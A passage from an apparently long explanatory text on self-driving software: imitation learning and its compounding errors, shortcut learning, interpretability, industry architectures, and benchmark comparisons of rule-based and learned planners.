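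The method dates back at least to the late 1980s, when Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University used it to train ALVINN, a three-layer network that steered a van. In 2016 NVIDIA trained a deeper network, with about 250,000 weights, to steer from camera images. Waymo's ChauffeurNet, from 2018, planned the car's path but got its view of the road from separate perception software.

### Why small errors grow

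Good drivers correct their errors while they are still small, so recordings of their driving contain few views of the road from a car that is off course and few examples of how to recover from a large error. If a car controlled by a network trained on these recordings drifts 30 centimetres to the right, the network's next action is less reliable, and the car may drift further.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how bad this can get. Suppose a drive consists of *T* decisions, and the network makes a mistake with probability *ε* in scenes like the recorded ones. If each step costs between 0 and 1, then

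expected cost of the network's drive ≤ expected cost of the driver's drive + *T*²*ε*.

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains where the square comes from. The first mistake comes at step *t* with probability *ε*(1 − *ε*)^(*t*−1). If the car never recovers, it gets all *T* − *t* + 1 steps from *t* onward wrong. Multiplying that number by its probability and adding over every *t* gives about *εT*²/2 expected mistakes when mistakes are rare.

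A network that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a one-minute drive (*T* = 600). If it errs once in 10,000 decisions and its mistakes do no further harm, it averages 0.06 mistakes per drive. If every decision after the first mistake is also wrong, the average is 17.7, and the bound allows up to 36. In 94 drives out of 100 there are no mistakes, and in the other six the network gets every decision wrong for about half the minute on average. Doubling the drive to two minutes raises the average about fourfold, to 69 mistakes.

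To remedy this, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed training the network on the situations that its own mistakes lead to. Their paper, *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, calls the method DAgger, for dataset aggregation. The network drives, an expert says what she would have done in each situation it reached, and the program adds her answers to the data and retrains the network. After enough rounds, the extra penalty is limited to roughly *uTε*, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the penalty if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If she can always recover within a second, or ten steps, the limit for the one-minute drive is 0.6 instead of 36, provided the network errs as rarely in these new situations. Ross and colleagues tested the method on two video games, a kart race and Super Mario Bros.

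DAgger is harder to use on a road, partly because the network has to make mistakes there. The expert also has to give the right action while the network is in control, so she never sees the effect of her own steering. When Wallis's drivers couldn't see the result of their steering, they left out half of a lane change. An expert labelling recorded drives can at least see the road, but she may still choose worse actions than she would if she were driving.

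Engineers have therefore looked for ways to produce corrections without asking a person for them. NVIDIA's 2016 car had extra cameras to the left and right of the main one. Each side camera showed the road as it would look if the car had drifted, and the engineers paired its image with the steering that would bring the car back. For ChauffeurNet, Waymo's engineers altered recorded drives so that the car started out of position and had to return.

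The quadratic growth can be avoided. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) examined a loss based on the probability the network gives to the expert's actual choice. They proved that, for an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, the gap between the network's performance and the expert's grows only in proportion to the length of the task. This assumes that the network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. In their simulations of a walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitation worse.

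Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that such proofs rely on matching the expert's choice exactly, which a network can do with a chess move but not with a steering angle. They constructed systems that settle on their own after a disturbance, and proved that a simple imitator's error can still grow exponentially with the number of steps. They designed these systems to be difficult, so the result shows that errors can grow this way, not that they usually do.

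Simchowitz and colleagues also found ways to avoid this growth, such as having the network commit to several actions at a time or training it on demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations. The second method suggests that a network learns more from a driver who drifts a little and corrects herself than from one who holds her line perfectly. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops both ideas.

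### Learning what drivers want

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program tries to infer what drivers are aiming for instead of copying what they do. An engineer lists things that drivers might care about, such as waiting time and safety margin, and the program finds how much weight each needs to explain the drivers' recorded choices.

Take the left turn again, and let *R* be the value, or *reward*, of an option. A common assumption is that drivers usually pick the better option but not always:

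chance of going = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*go − *R*wait)).

Suppose that going now reduces a driver's safety margin by one second. At one junction it saves 6 seconds of waiting, and 73 percent of drivers go. At another it saves 12 seconds, and 95 percent go. If *a* is the value of a second saved and *b* the value of a second of margin, the formula gives 6*a* − *b* = 1 and 12*a* − *b* = 3. So *a* is ⅓ and *b* is 1, which means these drivers treat a second of margin as worth three seconds of waiting, though none of them could have given that figure.

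This result is readable because somebody named the two quantities beforehand. A network that computes the reward directly from the scene can account for far more, but nobody can read off what a second of margin is worth.

The method also assumes that drivers see correctly. If a driver pulls out in front of a motorcycle because she has misjudged its speed, the program will produce a model in which she cares less about hitting motorcycles than about hitting cars.

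In *reinforcement learning*, a network practises driving in a simulator, receives rewards and penalties, and adjusts its weights to earn more reward. Because it makes its own mistakes, it learns to recover from them, and it can find manoeuvres that no recorded driver made. But engineers usually write at least part of the reward. *Compound AI* (Agarwal, 2026) describes General Motors' design, which, for example, rewards progress and safety and penalises collisions and crossed boundaries. Someone still has to decide how much progress is worth a slightly higher risk of a collision, which is the same problem as deciding how much weight to give the puddle.

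The simulator also has to be realistic. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns against just replaying recorded traffic, because the other cars don't react to the automated car. Networks can now generate traffic that does react. Waymo (2026) introduced one that produces artificial camera and lidar data, for example of a vehicle coming the wrong way. Ashok Elluswamy's talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) describes a similar simulator. His team took a recorded night drive in which the car had gone too close to a man walking a dog, and reran it in the simulator with newer software, which gave the man and dog more room.

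Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company combines these methods. A program called the Critic searches real drives for poor behaviour. Waymo's system then generates better alternatives, adds them to the training data and tests the new software in simulation. This resembles DAgger, except that software replaces the expert.

Waymo derives its driving software, its simulator and its Critic from the same large network. If that network has learned something wrongly, such as how cyclists behave at a roundabout, the simulator may reproduce the error and the Critic may fail to detect it. Waymo has some protection against this because its cars meet real cyclists every day and people review its evidence before it releases new software.

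Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of people driving, but its cars have now driven far more miles without a driver than those recordings cover. So although the software still starts from human judgement, more and more of its training comes from its own driving and a critic's evaluations of that driving.

### The right action for the wrong reason

A network can closely match a driver's recorded actions without using anything that the driver noticed. Suppose a driver brakes once in a minute. At ten decisions a second, she changes her action only twice in 600 decisions, once to press the pedal and once to release it. A network that always repeats the driver's previous action is therefore right 99.7 percent of the time. If it took control of a car that was not already braking, it would never brake, because it would keep repeating its own previous action.

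*Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) reviews why learned planners fail and lists this shortcut and two others that researchers have documented. Some planners rely on the car's own speed and motion more than on the scene. Others depend on the target point, the place on the route that the navigation system gives them to aim for.

One standard test compares a planner's path for the next few seconds with the path a human driver took. Look reports published results in which the path from UniAD, a well-known research system that drives from camera images, was 0.66 metres from the human path on average. The average was 0.35 metres for a small network that received the car's own motion but no images. Cars mostly keep the same motion over the next three seconds, so a network without images can do well on this test even though it would drive into a stopped truck.

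A network that relies on the car's own speed can also leave the car stuck. Felipe Codevilla and colleagues described this problem in 2019, in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. In recordings, a car that is stationary at one moment is nearly always stationary at the next, so their networks learned to keep a stopped car where it was and had trouble getting it moving again.

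In the same year, Pim de Haan and colleagues gave a simple example of a network confusing an effect with a cause. In their example, a light on the dashboard comes on when the driver brakes. If the dashboard is in the picture, the network may learn to brake when the light is on. If it isn't, the network has to learn to brake for what is on the road, such as a pedestrian. So giving the network more information can make it drive worse. Elluswamy similarly worries that Tesla's network might learn to treat shaking tree branches as a reason to brake.

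More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the dashboard light comes on in every recording of braking. Engineers have to break the link between the two. During training, Waymo's engineers hid the car's past movements from ChauffeurNet in half of the examples, so that it could not rely on them. Simulation also helps, since a network that just repeats its past movements soon hits something and is penalized. Elluswamy relies partly on the size of Tesla's fleet to supply unusual cases. This should help with the branches, because cars often pass shaking branches without braking.

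A network can also copy a habit without the judgement that makes it acceptable. Tesla's *Article 39*, its evidence for a European exemption, describes a network that imitates high-quality, safe human driving. Tesla asks for permission for the car to exceed the detected speed limit in some cases to suit the surrounding traffic. It examined 708 European samples in which the car had done so. In 98 percent of the high-speed cases, the car was going no faster than the median speed of the traffic around it. Tesla presents this as appropriate behaviour, and it may be, but a network that had only learned to keep pace with surrounding traffic would produce the same figure.

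Tesla also argues that the way its network chooses a path makes the network incompatible with traditional rule-based regulations. But a speed limit applies to what a car does, however its software decides, and an engineer could cap the speed of a car driven by any network. Tesla has a stronger argument against particular rules, which is that they would prevent actions it considers safe.

### Weights without meanings

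It would be easier to catch shortcuts if engineers could look inside a network and see what it was using. A single unit in a network might calculate

output = the larger of 0 and 0.8*p* − 0.3*q* + 0.1*r*.

If *p*, *q* and *r* were the gap, the speed and the rainfall, an engineer could read this as a rule. But in a network they are the outputs of earlier units, which combine the outputs of units before them, and so on back to the camera's pixels. The result feeds into many later units. One weight may affect how the car treats cyclists, wet roads and parked vans, and no single weight contains the decision to wait.

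Engineers can print every weight in a network, but training doesn't produce a description of what the weights represent. The loss depends on the network's action, so training doesn't favour weights that a person could interpret.

By Elluswamy's rough estimate, 30 seconds of video and other sensor data come to about two billion pieces of input, which the network has to reduce to two outputs, steering and acceleration. He said this makes training difficult, because many patterns in so much data will coincide with braking without being a reason for it. It also makes it just as hard to find out which pattern the network used.

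The difference matters most when engineers have to fix a fault. Uber's engineers could find the one-second delay in their software and remove it. If a network had learned a similar delay, there would be no line of code to delete, so engineers would have to retrain it on examples of prompt braking and then test whether anything else had changed. Elluswamy said that training one large network on all the difficult cases together keeps the fix for one fault from causing another. He also said that evaluation is the hardest problem in self-driving.

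### The part that was already opaque

Perception was the first of the three jobs to be done largely by learned networks. Waymo's early software used one network to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turned green. Prediction came next. In February 2024, an account in Automotive Engineering (2024) described prediction as a task that suited machine learning and planning as still "fairly rule-based".

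Perception is arguably the most tacit of the three. Polanyi gave recognising a face as an example of knowledge people can't put into words, and nobody has managed to write rules that reliably pick out a pedestrian from the brightness of a million pixels. A network can learn to do it from labelled pictures, because people can easily identify a pedestrian without explaining how they know.

Even a car with a rule-based planner relies on an opaque network. "Stop if there is an obstacle within stopping distance" is a readable rule, but a network classifies the grey patch ahead as an obstacle or a shadow. Look connected sixteen hand-written planners to UniAD's perception, and some drove better than UniAD's learned planner. Before any written rule applied, though, the network had already produced a list of objects, a forecast of where each would go and a map of where the car could drive.

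This weakens the case for calling such a car interpretable, though a readable planner still makes it easier to tell which part of the software caused a crash.

### What a list of objects leaves out

The list that makes a modular system readable also limits what its planner can know. Imagine two pedestrians, each standing half a metre from the kerb and 20 metres ahead. One is leaning forward and looking at the road, and the other has her back to it and is talking to a friend. Most drivers would slow down for the first. But if perception reports both as

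pedestrian, 20 m ahead, 0.5 m from kerb, speed 0,

the planner has to treat them alike. No rule, and no amount of training, can recover a difference that the list has left out.

An engineer who thinks of posture can add it to the list, and might then add gaze direction, a hand on a pushchair and a dog pulling on its lead. Each is easy to add, but somebody has to think of it and the perception system has to be trained to detect it. Listing hazards poses the same difficulty.

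This is one of Tesla's main reasons for abandoning separate modules. Elluswamy called the boundaries between them artificial bottlenecks, convenient for developers but bad for the system. He used the chickens and geese from his earlier talk to argue that nobody could define a set of categories for what a bird intends to do. In another of his clips, a car ahead skids on a slippery road, hits a barrier and comes back across the lane. Tesla's software begins to slow the Tesla as the other car starts to lose control, while that car is still heading out of the way. A prediction module that extended the skidding car's current path would have predicted that the lane would clear.

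The skid is a less convincing example of something only a network could handle. "Slow down if the car ahead is no longer pointing the way it is moving" is a readable rule that needs only two quantities, both of which a modular system could measure. The birds are better evidence, because the cue is how a bird stands, and nobody has a good vocabulary for that.

Uncertainty can also get lost. If the perception system assigns a 60 percent probability to a shape being a cyclist but outputs only "cyclist", the planner gets the same input as it would if the detection were certain. Elluswamy accepts that passing on probabilities is technically possible, but he doesn't think it works very well in practice.

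### What companies were building in 2026

The companies have largely settled on training the whole system together while keeping some of its results readable, but they differ in how much depends on those results. The table is based on Waymo's two accounts, Agarwal's article for General Motors and Elluswamy's 2026 talk.

| | What it trains as a whole | What stays readable | What checks the result |
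|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Everything from sensor data to the car's path | Objects, their attributes and the road layout | A separate layer that examines every proposed path |
| General Motors | Everything from sensor data to the car's path | Tracked objects and a map | Limits based on physics, drivable space and safety margins |
| Tesla | One network from sensor data to steering and acceleration | Extra outputs such as vehicles, traffic lights, road edges and sentences | Two copies of the network, on separate chips, that cross-check each other |

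Waymo and General Motors both avoid the bottleneck by sending the planner *embeddings* along with the readable list. Embeddings are long strings of learned numbers that can carry whatever the list leaves out, including a pedestrian's posture. But they also make the list a less reliable guide to the planner's decision. The planner in a strictly modular car can react only to what is on the list, whereas a car with one of these newer designs may brake because of something in the embeddings while the list shows a pedestrian standing still.

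Tesla's extra outputs are further from the decision. Elluswamy compared them to reasoning traces, and said that if the car gets too close to a parked car, engineers can check whether it misjudged the shape of the space. This helps them find faults, but a network can produce a correct picture of the parked car with one set of weights and steer with another, so a correct picture doesn't prove that the steering was based on it.

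The checks have limits too. Tesla's second copy protects against a failed chip, but it would probably repeat any mistake the network had learned. General Motors' limits on physics and drivable space are closer to written rules, though Agarwal's design gets the map and the tracked objects from learned perception. Waymo describes its checking layer as an independent, hard backstop that enforces physical limits and traffic law, but also says the layer is based on AI. In Waymo's 2025 account, the main network produces signals used to check its own paths, so the network and the checking layer may share some errors.

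Each company's reasons fit its commercial position. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at the scale it operates, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). He pointed out that even the best AI models still make things up, and that a car cannot undo a mistake and try again. Axios noted that the standards Waymo wants would also favour Waymo, because it has a long head start. Tesla's Elluswamy argued that modular systems look good in theory but can improve only so far, and supported this mainly with clips of good driving. Agarwal claims that General Motors' approach has the advantages of both, but gives no test results.

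Wayve, a British company that sells driving software to carmakers, goes further towards a single network. It trains one model for the entire driving task and argues that this adapts more easily to new cities, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, also gave a business reason in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. Wayve's customers want different things, and it would rather spread its costs over one general system than build a network for each.

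NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1, which combines vision, language and action, makes part of its process readable by producing a written chain of reasoning along with the car's path. NVIDIA aims it at rare situations, where there are few human drives to copy. *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) reviews models of this kind and discusses written reasoning as a safeguard. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents EMMA, a Waymo research model that goes directly from images and text to a path. In its cars, however, Waymo uses a language model only for slower judgements, such as whether to turn round when a vehicle ahead is on fire, because it finds such models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space.

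## Do systems that cannot be read drive better than those that can?

Waymo, General Motors and Tesla all train their planners on data, but that doesn't show that a readable planner would drive worse. Comparing the two kinds of planner requires giving them the same test, which researchers have now done several times.

### What the trade-off claims

Comparing one readable system with one opaque system proves little, because either may be a poor example of its kind. Whether there is a trade-off between readability and driving performance depends on the best systems possible at each level of readability. Let *S*(*r*) be the highest driving score that any system with readability of at least *r* can reach. Raising *r* can only rule systems out, so *S*(*r*) either stays level or falls. There is a trade-off wherever it falls, and the size of the fall is the driving score lost by requiring more readability.

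Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, make this argument for classifiers, which are programs that sort things into categories. They don't try to define readability. They assume that somebody has marked certain classifiers as readable, and work out what happens if a training program has to choose from those. The readable classifiers also belong to the full set, so

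lowest error of any classifier ≤ lowest error of any readable classifier.

Readable systems may drive as well as opaque ones, although this seems to favour the opaque ones. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) warns against assuming in advance that making a system readable worsens its performance.

A training program also rarely finds the best classifier in the set. It finds the one that did best on its training examples, which may have been partly luck. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore split the error in two:

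error = error of the best classifier in the set + extra error from not picking the best one.

A larger set of possible planners lowers the error rate of the best one in the set, but it tends to increase how far training falls short of that best one, because more planners will fit the examples by chance. Suppose the best planner of any kind makes a bad choice in 2 percent of situations and the best readable one in 4 percent. With unlimited data, the opaque planner is better. With little data, training might produce a readable planner half a percentage point worse than the best readable one, and an opaque planner three points worse than the best opaque one. The readable planner would then make bad choices in 4.5 percent of situations and the opaque one in 5 percent.

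Readable systems can also take more effort to build. Dziugaite and colleagues mention a case in which finding a short logical formula that fits the data takes an impractical amount of computing, while finding a longer one is easy. A benchmark includes only systems that somebody has built, so it may leave out readable systems that would perform well but are harder to produce. Nobody has a numerical scale of readability for driving software, so in practice *r* has three rough levels: fully opaque systems, systems that combine a readable planner with opaque perception, and fully readable systems.

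### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that more accurate models must be harder to interpret. She thinks most people who believe in this trade-off have never checked whether it exists. She criticises a well-known chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as methods become easier to explain. The chart was not based on data, and its axes had no units.

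Rudin once worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, some dating from the 1890s. On a fixed set of data, the methods differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Being able to interpret the results helped the team much more, because it exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. The most accurate of their final models were simple.

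Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It needs more than 130 pieces of information. On data from one Florida county, three rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well. However, COMPAS is opaque mainly because its owner keeps it secret. Rudin says it would probably be readable if it were published, so the example doesn't show that three rules can match a large neural network.

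Rudin also gives a reason to expect that accurate, readable models exist. Finite data usually allow many different models that are almost equally accurate, and if that group is large and varied enough, it probably includes a readable one. She presents this as a theory and only suspects that such groups are often large. The theory seems plausible for planning a car's path, since a good driver can brake slightly earlier or later, or pass a parked van with a little more or less room, and still drive well.

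Most of Rudin's examples use *structured data*, in which each item, such as a person's age, means something by itself, unlike a single pixel in an image. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, accept that neural networks have the advantage over other methods on raw data such as images, but argue that one can build readable networks for these cases without losing accuracy. *Tackling COVID-19 through Responsible AI Innovation* (2020), a response to Rudin's earlier article, objects that some of the most important medical uses of machine learning, such as reading scans, have come from black boxes working on complex data.

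Later results on images are mixed. One readable design compares parts of a photograph with learned examples, so it might identify a sparrow because the head resembles a typical sparrow's. *OPAL* (2026) reports that a network of this type equalled or beat its ordinary counterpart in 39 of 45 experiments and was never more than one percentage point worse. Another design scores a picture for named features and then decides from those scores. *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that such classifiers still trail black boxes by 2.4 to 3.5 points on average. It also reports that they can be quite accurate when the named features are random words, in which case the names do not explain the decision.

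Even the sparrow network is only partly readable. A person can see which example it matched, but learned numbers determine what counts as a match. The tests also involved sorting photographs of birds, dogs and flowers, which is very different from detecting a cyclist in the rain.

If Rudin is right, requiring software to be readable should make planning only slightly worse, because planning works from a list of objects with positions and speeds, but it might make perception much worse, because perception starts from pixels. Researchers have tested the prediction about planning.

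### An old formula beats the networks

nuPlan is a simulator and set of tests built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. In its closed-loop test, a planner controls a simulated car for 15 seconds and gets a score from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort, keeping to the speed limit and staying clear of collisions. Causing a crash usually reduces the score for that drive to zero. In the open-loop test, the planner's path for the next eight seconds only has to match the one the human driver took.

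Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, entered the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula from 2000 for following the car ahead:

acceleration = *a*[1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^*δ* − (*s*\*/*s*)²].

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *s* the gap to the car ahead and *s*\* the safety margin. An engineer chooses the constants *a* and *δ*. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second with a target of 15, a margin of 20 metres, *a* = 1 and *δ* = 4. If the gap is 40 metres, the car speeds up at 0.55 metres per second squared. At 20 metres it slows slightly, and at 10 metres it brakes at 3.2 metres per second squared.

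This formula scored higher in closed loop than every learned planner in the comparison. Dauner and colleagues then extended it into a planner called PDM-Closed, which works as follows:

1. It finds the centre of the lane along the route.
2. It forecasts where other road users will go by assuming that they keep their present speed and direction.
3. It runs the formula at five target speeds, along the lane centre and one metre to either side, which gives 15 possible paths.
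4. It simulates each path for four seconds and scores it for obeying traffic rules, progress and comfort.
5. It takes the path with the best score, but makes an emergency stop if even that path would lead to a collision within two seconds.

| Planner | Kind | Closed-loop score | Open-loop score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92 | 42 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rule-based | 77 | 38 |
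| PlanCNN | Learned | 72 | 64 |
| GC-PGP | Learned | 55 | 83 |
| PDM-Open | Learned, with no information about other cars | 54 | 86 |
| Urban Driver | Learned | 50 | 82 |

(The closed-loop scores are for simulated traffic that reacts to the car.)

The planners that best matched the human driver's path drove worst. PDM-Open came first in the open-loop test although it used only the lane centre and the car's own recent motion, a shortcut much like the one used by the network without images described earlier.

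Dauner and colleagues also won the 2023 nuPlan contest, ahead of 24 other teams, with a version that included a network. The contest counted both open-loop and closed-loop tests, so they let the network adjust the planned path to look more like a human's, but only beyond the first two seconds. nuPlan's simulator uses only those first two seconds to control the car, so the network raised the open-loop score without affecting the driving. When they let the network adjust the whole path, the closed-loop score fell from 92 to 58.

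### How much help PDM-Closed had

PDM-Closed received a detailed map and the exact position and speed of every object. No real car has perfect object data, but the learned planners in the comparison drove in the same simulator, so the perfect data doesn't explain why they did worse.

PDM-Closed chooses its path with a scoring function that closely resembles nuPlan's own, though later results suggest that this helped only a little. Look tested sixteen other rule-based planners on nuPlan, all of which chose paths by their own criteria. The best of them scored 90.0, against 92.8 for PDM-Closed, in traffic that replays the recording. However, Look did adjust the planners' settings using nuPlan's score on 84 training scenarios.

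PDM-Closed also can't change lanes. Dauner and colleagues explain that attempts often ended in a collision while the car was between two lanes. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested planners on rarer situations, such as a parked car blocking the lane or pedestrians crossing where drivers don't expect them. PDM-Closed's score fell from 92 to 42. It usually just stopped behind the parked car. With jaywalkers, it did worse than the simple formula it was based on because it didn't look far enough ahead when choosing its speed.

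Rare situations were hard for learned planners as well as rule-based ones, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks that rules don't generalise. The score of 42 was still the best overall of any planner in the test, and PDM-Open, which is learned, dropped from 54 to 25.

### Networks that suggest and rules that choose

Since 2023 the highest nuPlan scores have gone to planners that combine a network with written rules. In some, the network suggests several paths and the rules choose among them. In others, the rules refine the network's path. The table uses the scores that Look collected or measured. The hard scenarios are ones in which PDM-Closed performed poorly.

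| Test | Best with rules only | Best with learning only | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scenarios, replayed traffic | 92.8 | 91.3 | 94.3 |
| Ordinary scenarios, reacting traffic | 92.1 | 90.6 | 92.9 |
| Hard scenarios, replayed traffic | 75.3 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| Hard scenarios, reacting traffic | 79.3 | 69.2 | 82.0 |

In each row, the first column gives the best score for a fully readable planner, and the last gives the best score for any planner. The readable planner scores lower by between 0.8 and 4.8 points, depending on the test. Leaving out the rules lowers the score by more than readability does in three of the four rows, and by as much as 12.8 points in the last. The score of one learned planner, Diffusion Planner, rose from 82.8 to 92.9 on ordinary scenarios with reacting traffic after its designers added a refinement step.

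When a neural network suggests paths and rules choose among them, an engineer can read why the rules preferred one path to another, but not why the network suggested those paths. If none of the suggested paths is safe, the rules can't choose a safe one.

Rule-based planners can also be used to train networks. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, recorded how three rule-based planners, including PDM-Closed, reached their decisions, and turned each record into a short written account of the constraints, the options and the choice. They then trained a network to produce both the account and the path. With three cameras, its path error over three seconds was 45 percent lower than that of the same network trained on paths alone. But they measured that error against the planners' own paths, so the result shows that the network became better at copying the planners, and it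 may not drive any better than they do.

### Textbook planners on a network's perception

All the nuPlan results assume perfect object data. A readable planner might lose its advantage when it has to rely on a network that misses some objects and misplaces others. Look tested this by replacing the learned planner in UniAD, the research system that drives from camera images, with textbook planners.

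Look combined four methods for finding a path with four methods for choosing the car's movement along it, giving sixteen textbook planners. The simplest path method follows the road. The other three search for a way round stationary obstacles, and two of those consider only paths that a car could steer. The movement methods compare the car's planned position at each moment with the positions UniAD forecasts for other road users at that moment.

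The tests ran in HUGSIM, a simulator that produces realistic camera images from recordings of real streets and inserts extra cars. Some of these cars stand still, some come towards the test car or cross its path, and some steer straight at it. There are 436 scenarios. The score, from 0 to 100, is the share of the route the car completes multiplied by its average mark for avoiding collisions, staying on the road, keeping its distance and comfort.

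UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. The sixteen textbook planners averaged 33.5, and nine of them beat UniAD's, so a typical textbook planner was about as good as the learned one. The best scored 41.8. It searches for a steerable path using hybrid A\*, then calculates the best safe movement over the next three seconds. Picking the best of sixteen after seeing the results inflates its score a little, but its lead over UniAD was about seven times the standard error, and another planner that combined a steerable path with the same movement method scored 41.0. Look also used settings from a different set of recordings and didn't adjust them for HUGSIM.

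| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best textbook planner | Gain, with standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 | 18.8 ± 4.2 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 | 17.8 ± 4.1 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 | 15.1 ± 8.0 |
| Same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 | 10.8 ± 3.4 |
| Several types | 21.1 | 30.9 | 9.8 ± 5.4 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 | 8.1 ± 3.0 |
| Steers at the test car | 13.9 | 12.9 | −1.0 ± 2.8 |

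In one scenario, a stationary car is 20 metres ahead. UniAD detects it, but its planner keeps driving and hits it after four seconds. The textbook planner treats the same detection as an obstacle and passes on the left. Across all 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit the car in 31, and the best textbook planner hit it in 13.

The textbook planner does start more slowly, but caution can't be the main reason for its success. Look compared the two planners' speeds over the first four seconds. The gain was 14.6 points where the speeds were nearly equal, and only 4.0 where the textbook planner was much slower.

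Swapping the planners also helps to locate faults. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so the fault lay in UniAD's planner. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the cause could have been either perception or planning. Running the textbook planner with perfect object data would have distinguished these causes, but Look didn't do this.

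The readable textbook planner was no safer than UniAD's own planner when other cars steered at the test car, because it avoided the places where UniAD forecast those cars would be, and the forecasts didn't show them turning. In the worst cases, the test car had already passed when the other car arrived if UniAD's faster planner was driving, but was still there if the slower textbook planner was.

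HUGSIM may favour the best textbook planner because it doesn't penalise driving in the oncoming lane. nuPlan does, and the same planner scored only 81.6 there, well behind a simpler one that follows the map's route. Look found that planners that search for their own path tend to cut corners through the oncoming lane. HUGSIM also inserts only cars, so its results are weak evidence of how systems drive around pedestrians and cyclists.

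The more serious limitation is that Look replaced the planner of only one learned system, UniAD, which dates from 2023. A newer learned model, WA-JEPA, now has the highest score on the same 436 scenarios, at 44.9, three points more than the best textbook planner. It leads in the easier scenarios, while the textbook planner leads by 34.8 to 30.6 in the second-hardest of the four groups. The comparison isn't like for like, because WA-JEPA doesn't use UniAD's perception, and nobody has tried a textbook planner with WA-JEPA's.

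### Obeying the signs

Traffic signs should suit written rules, because the rules for obeying them already exist in writing. *TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) tested planners on rules for 34 signs, in situations where ignoring the sign offers an advantage. In one type, the shortest route to the destination is down a road that the sign forbids. A planner succeeds only if it obeys the sign and reaches the destination.

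Eight standard planners, some rule-based and some learned, succeeded in 2.9 to 9.0 percent of cases. CaRL, a learned planner, reached the destination more often than any other but had the lowest success rate, because it ignored nearly every sign. The Intelligent Driver Model also did badly, even though its formula is readable, because the formula has no term for signs.

Smirnova and colleagues then added the missing rules, such as braking before a stop line, as constraints on what each planner could do, without changing the planners themselves.

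| Planner | Kind | Success without sign rules | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent Driver Model | Rule-based | 7.2% | 76.9% |
| CaRL | Learned | 2.9% | 80.0% |
| PPO | Learned | 3.2% | 77.4% |
| PlanT-2 | Learned | 5.9% | 67.3% |

With the rules in place, the formula from 2000 came within about three points of the best learned planner, a gap the same size as those on nuPlan.

Smirnova and colleagues also tried teaching PlanT-2 the rules by example. They ran the rule-following planners through 23,200 training scenes, kept the best successful drives and trained the network on them. It then succeeded in 72.3 percent of tests. On a sample of the scenes, its success rate fell from 72.8 to 15.4 percent when they hid which sign was which, so it had learned to use the signs, not just to drive more carefully.

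After this training, PlanT-2 succeeded in 90.8 percent of cases where a sign required a detour or closed a lane, slightly more than the formula with written rules. Where it had to give way, at junctions, roundabouts and crosswalks, it succeeded in only 57.2 percent of cases, compared with 81.2 percent for the formula. If learning were best at dealing with other people, one would expect the opposite. However, the written rules had direct access to the sign's exact requirement, and most of PlanT-2's failures overall came from not reaching the destination. It broke the rule in only 3.4 percent of all tests.

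The experiment also fits Kambhampati's complaint about making software learn what people already know. The network needed tens of thousands of example drives from planners that already had the rules, and it still did slightly worse than a formula with the rules added. However, Smirnova and colleagues supplied the signs as data, so no planner had to recognise one by sight. They also tested only one rule at a time, so they didn't cover conflicts between rules.

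### Very small controllers

Readable planners such as PDM-Closed have too many lines of code for most people to hold in mind. Some researchers want controllers small enough to understand at a glance. One option is a *decision tree*, a chain of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. For a left turn, it might first check whether anyone is in the crosswalk, then whether the oncoming car is more than 90 metres away.

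A decision tree is readable only while it is small. A tree with three yes-or-no questions on each route from top to bottom has at most eight endings, while one with twenty can have more than a million.

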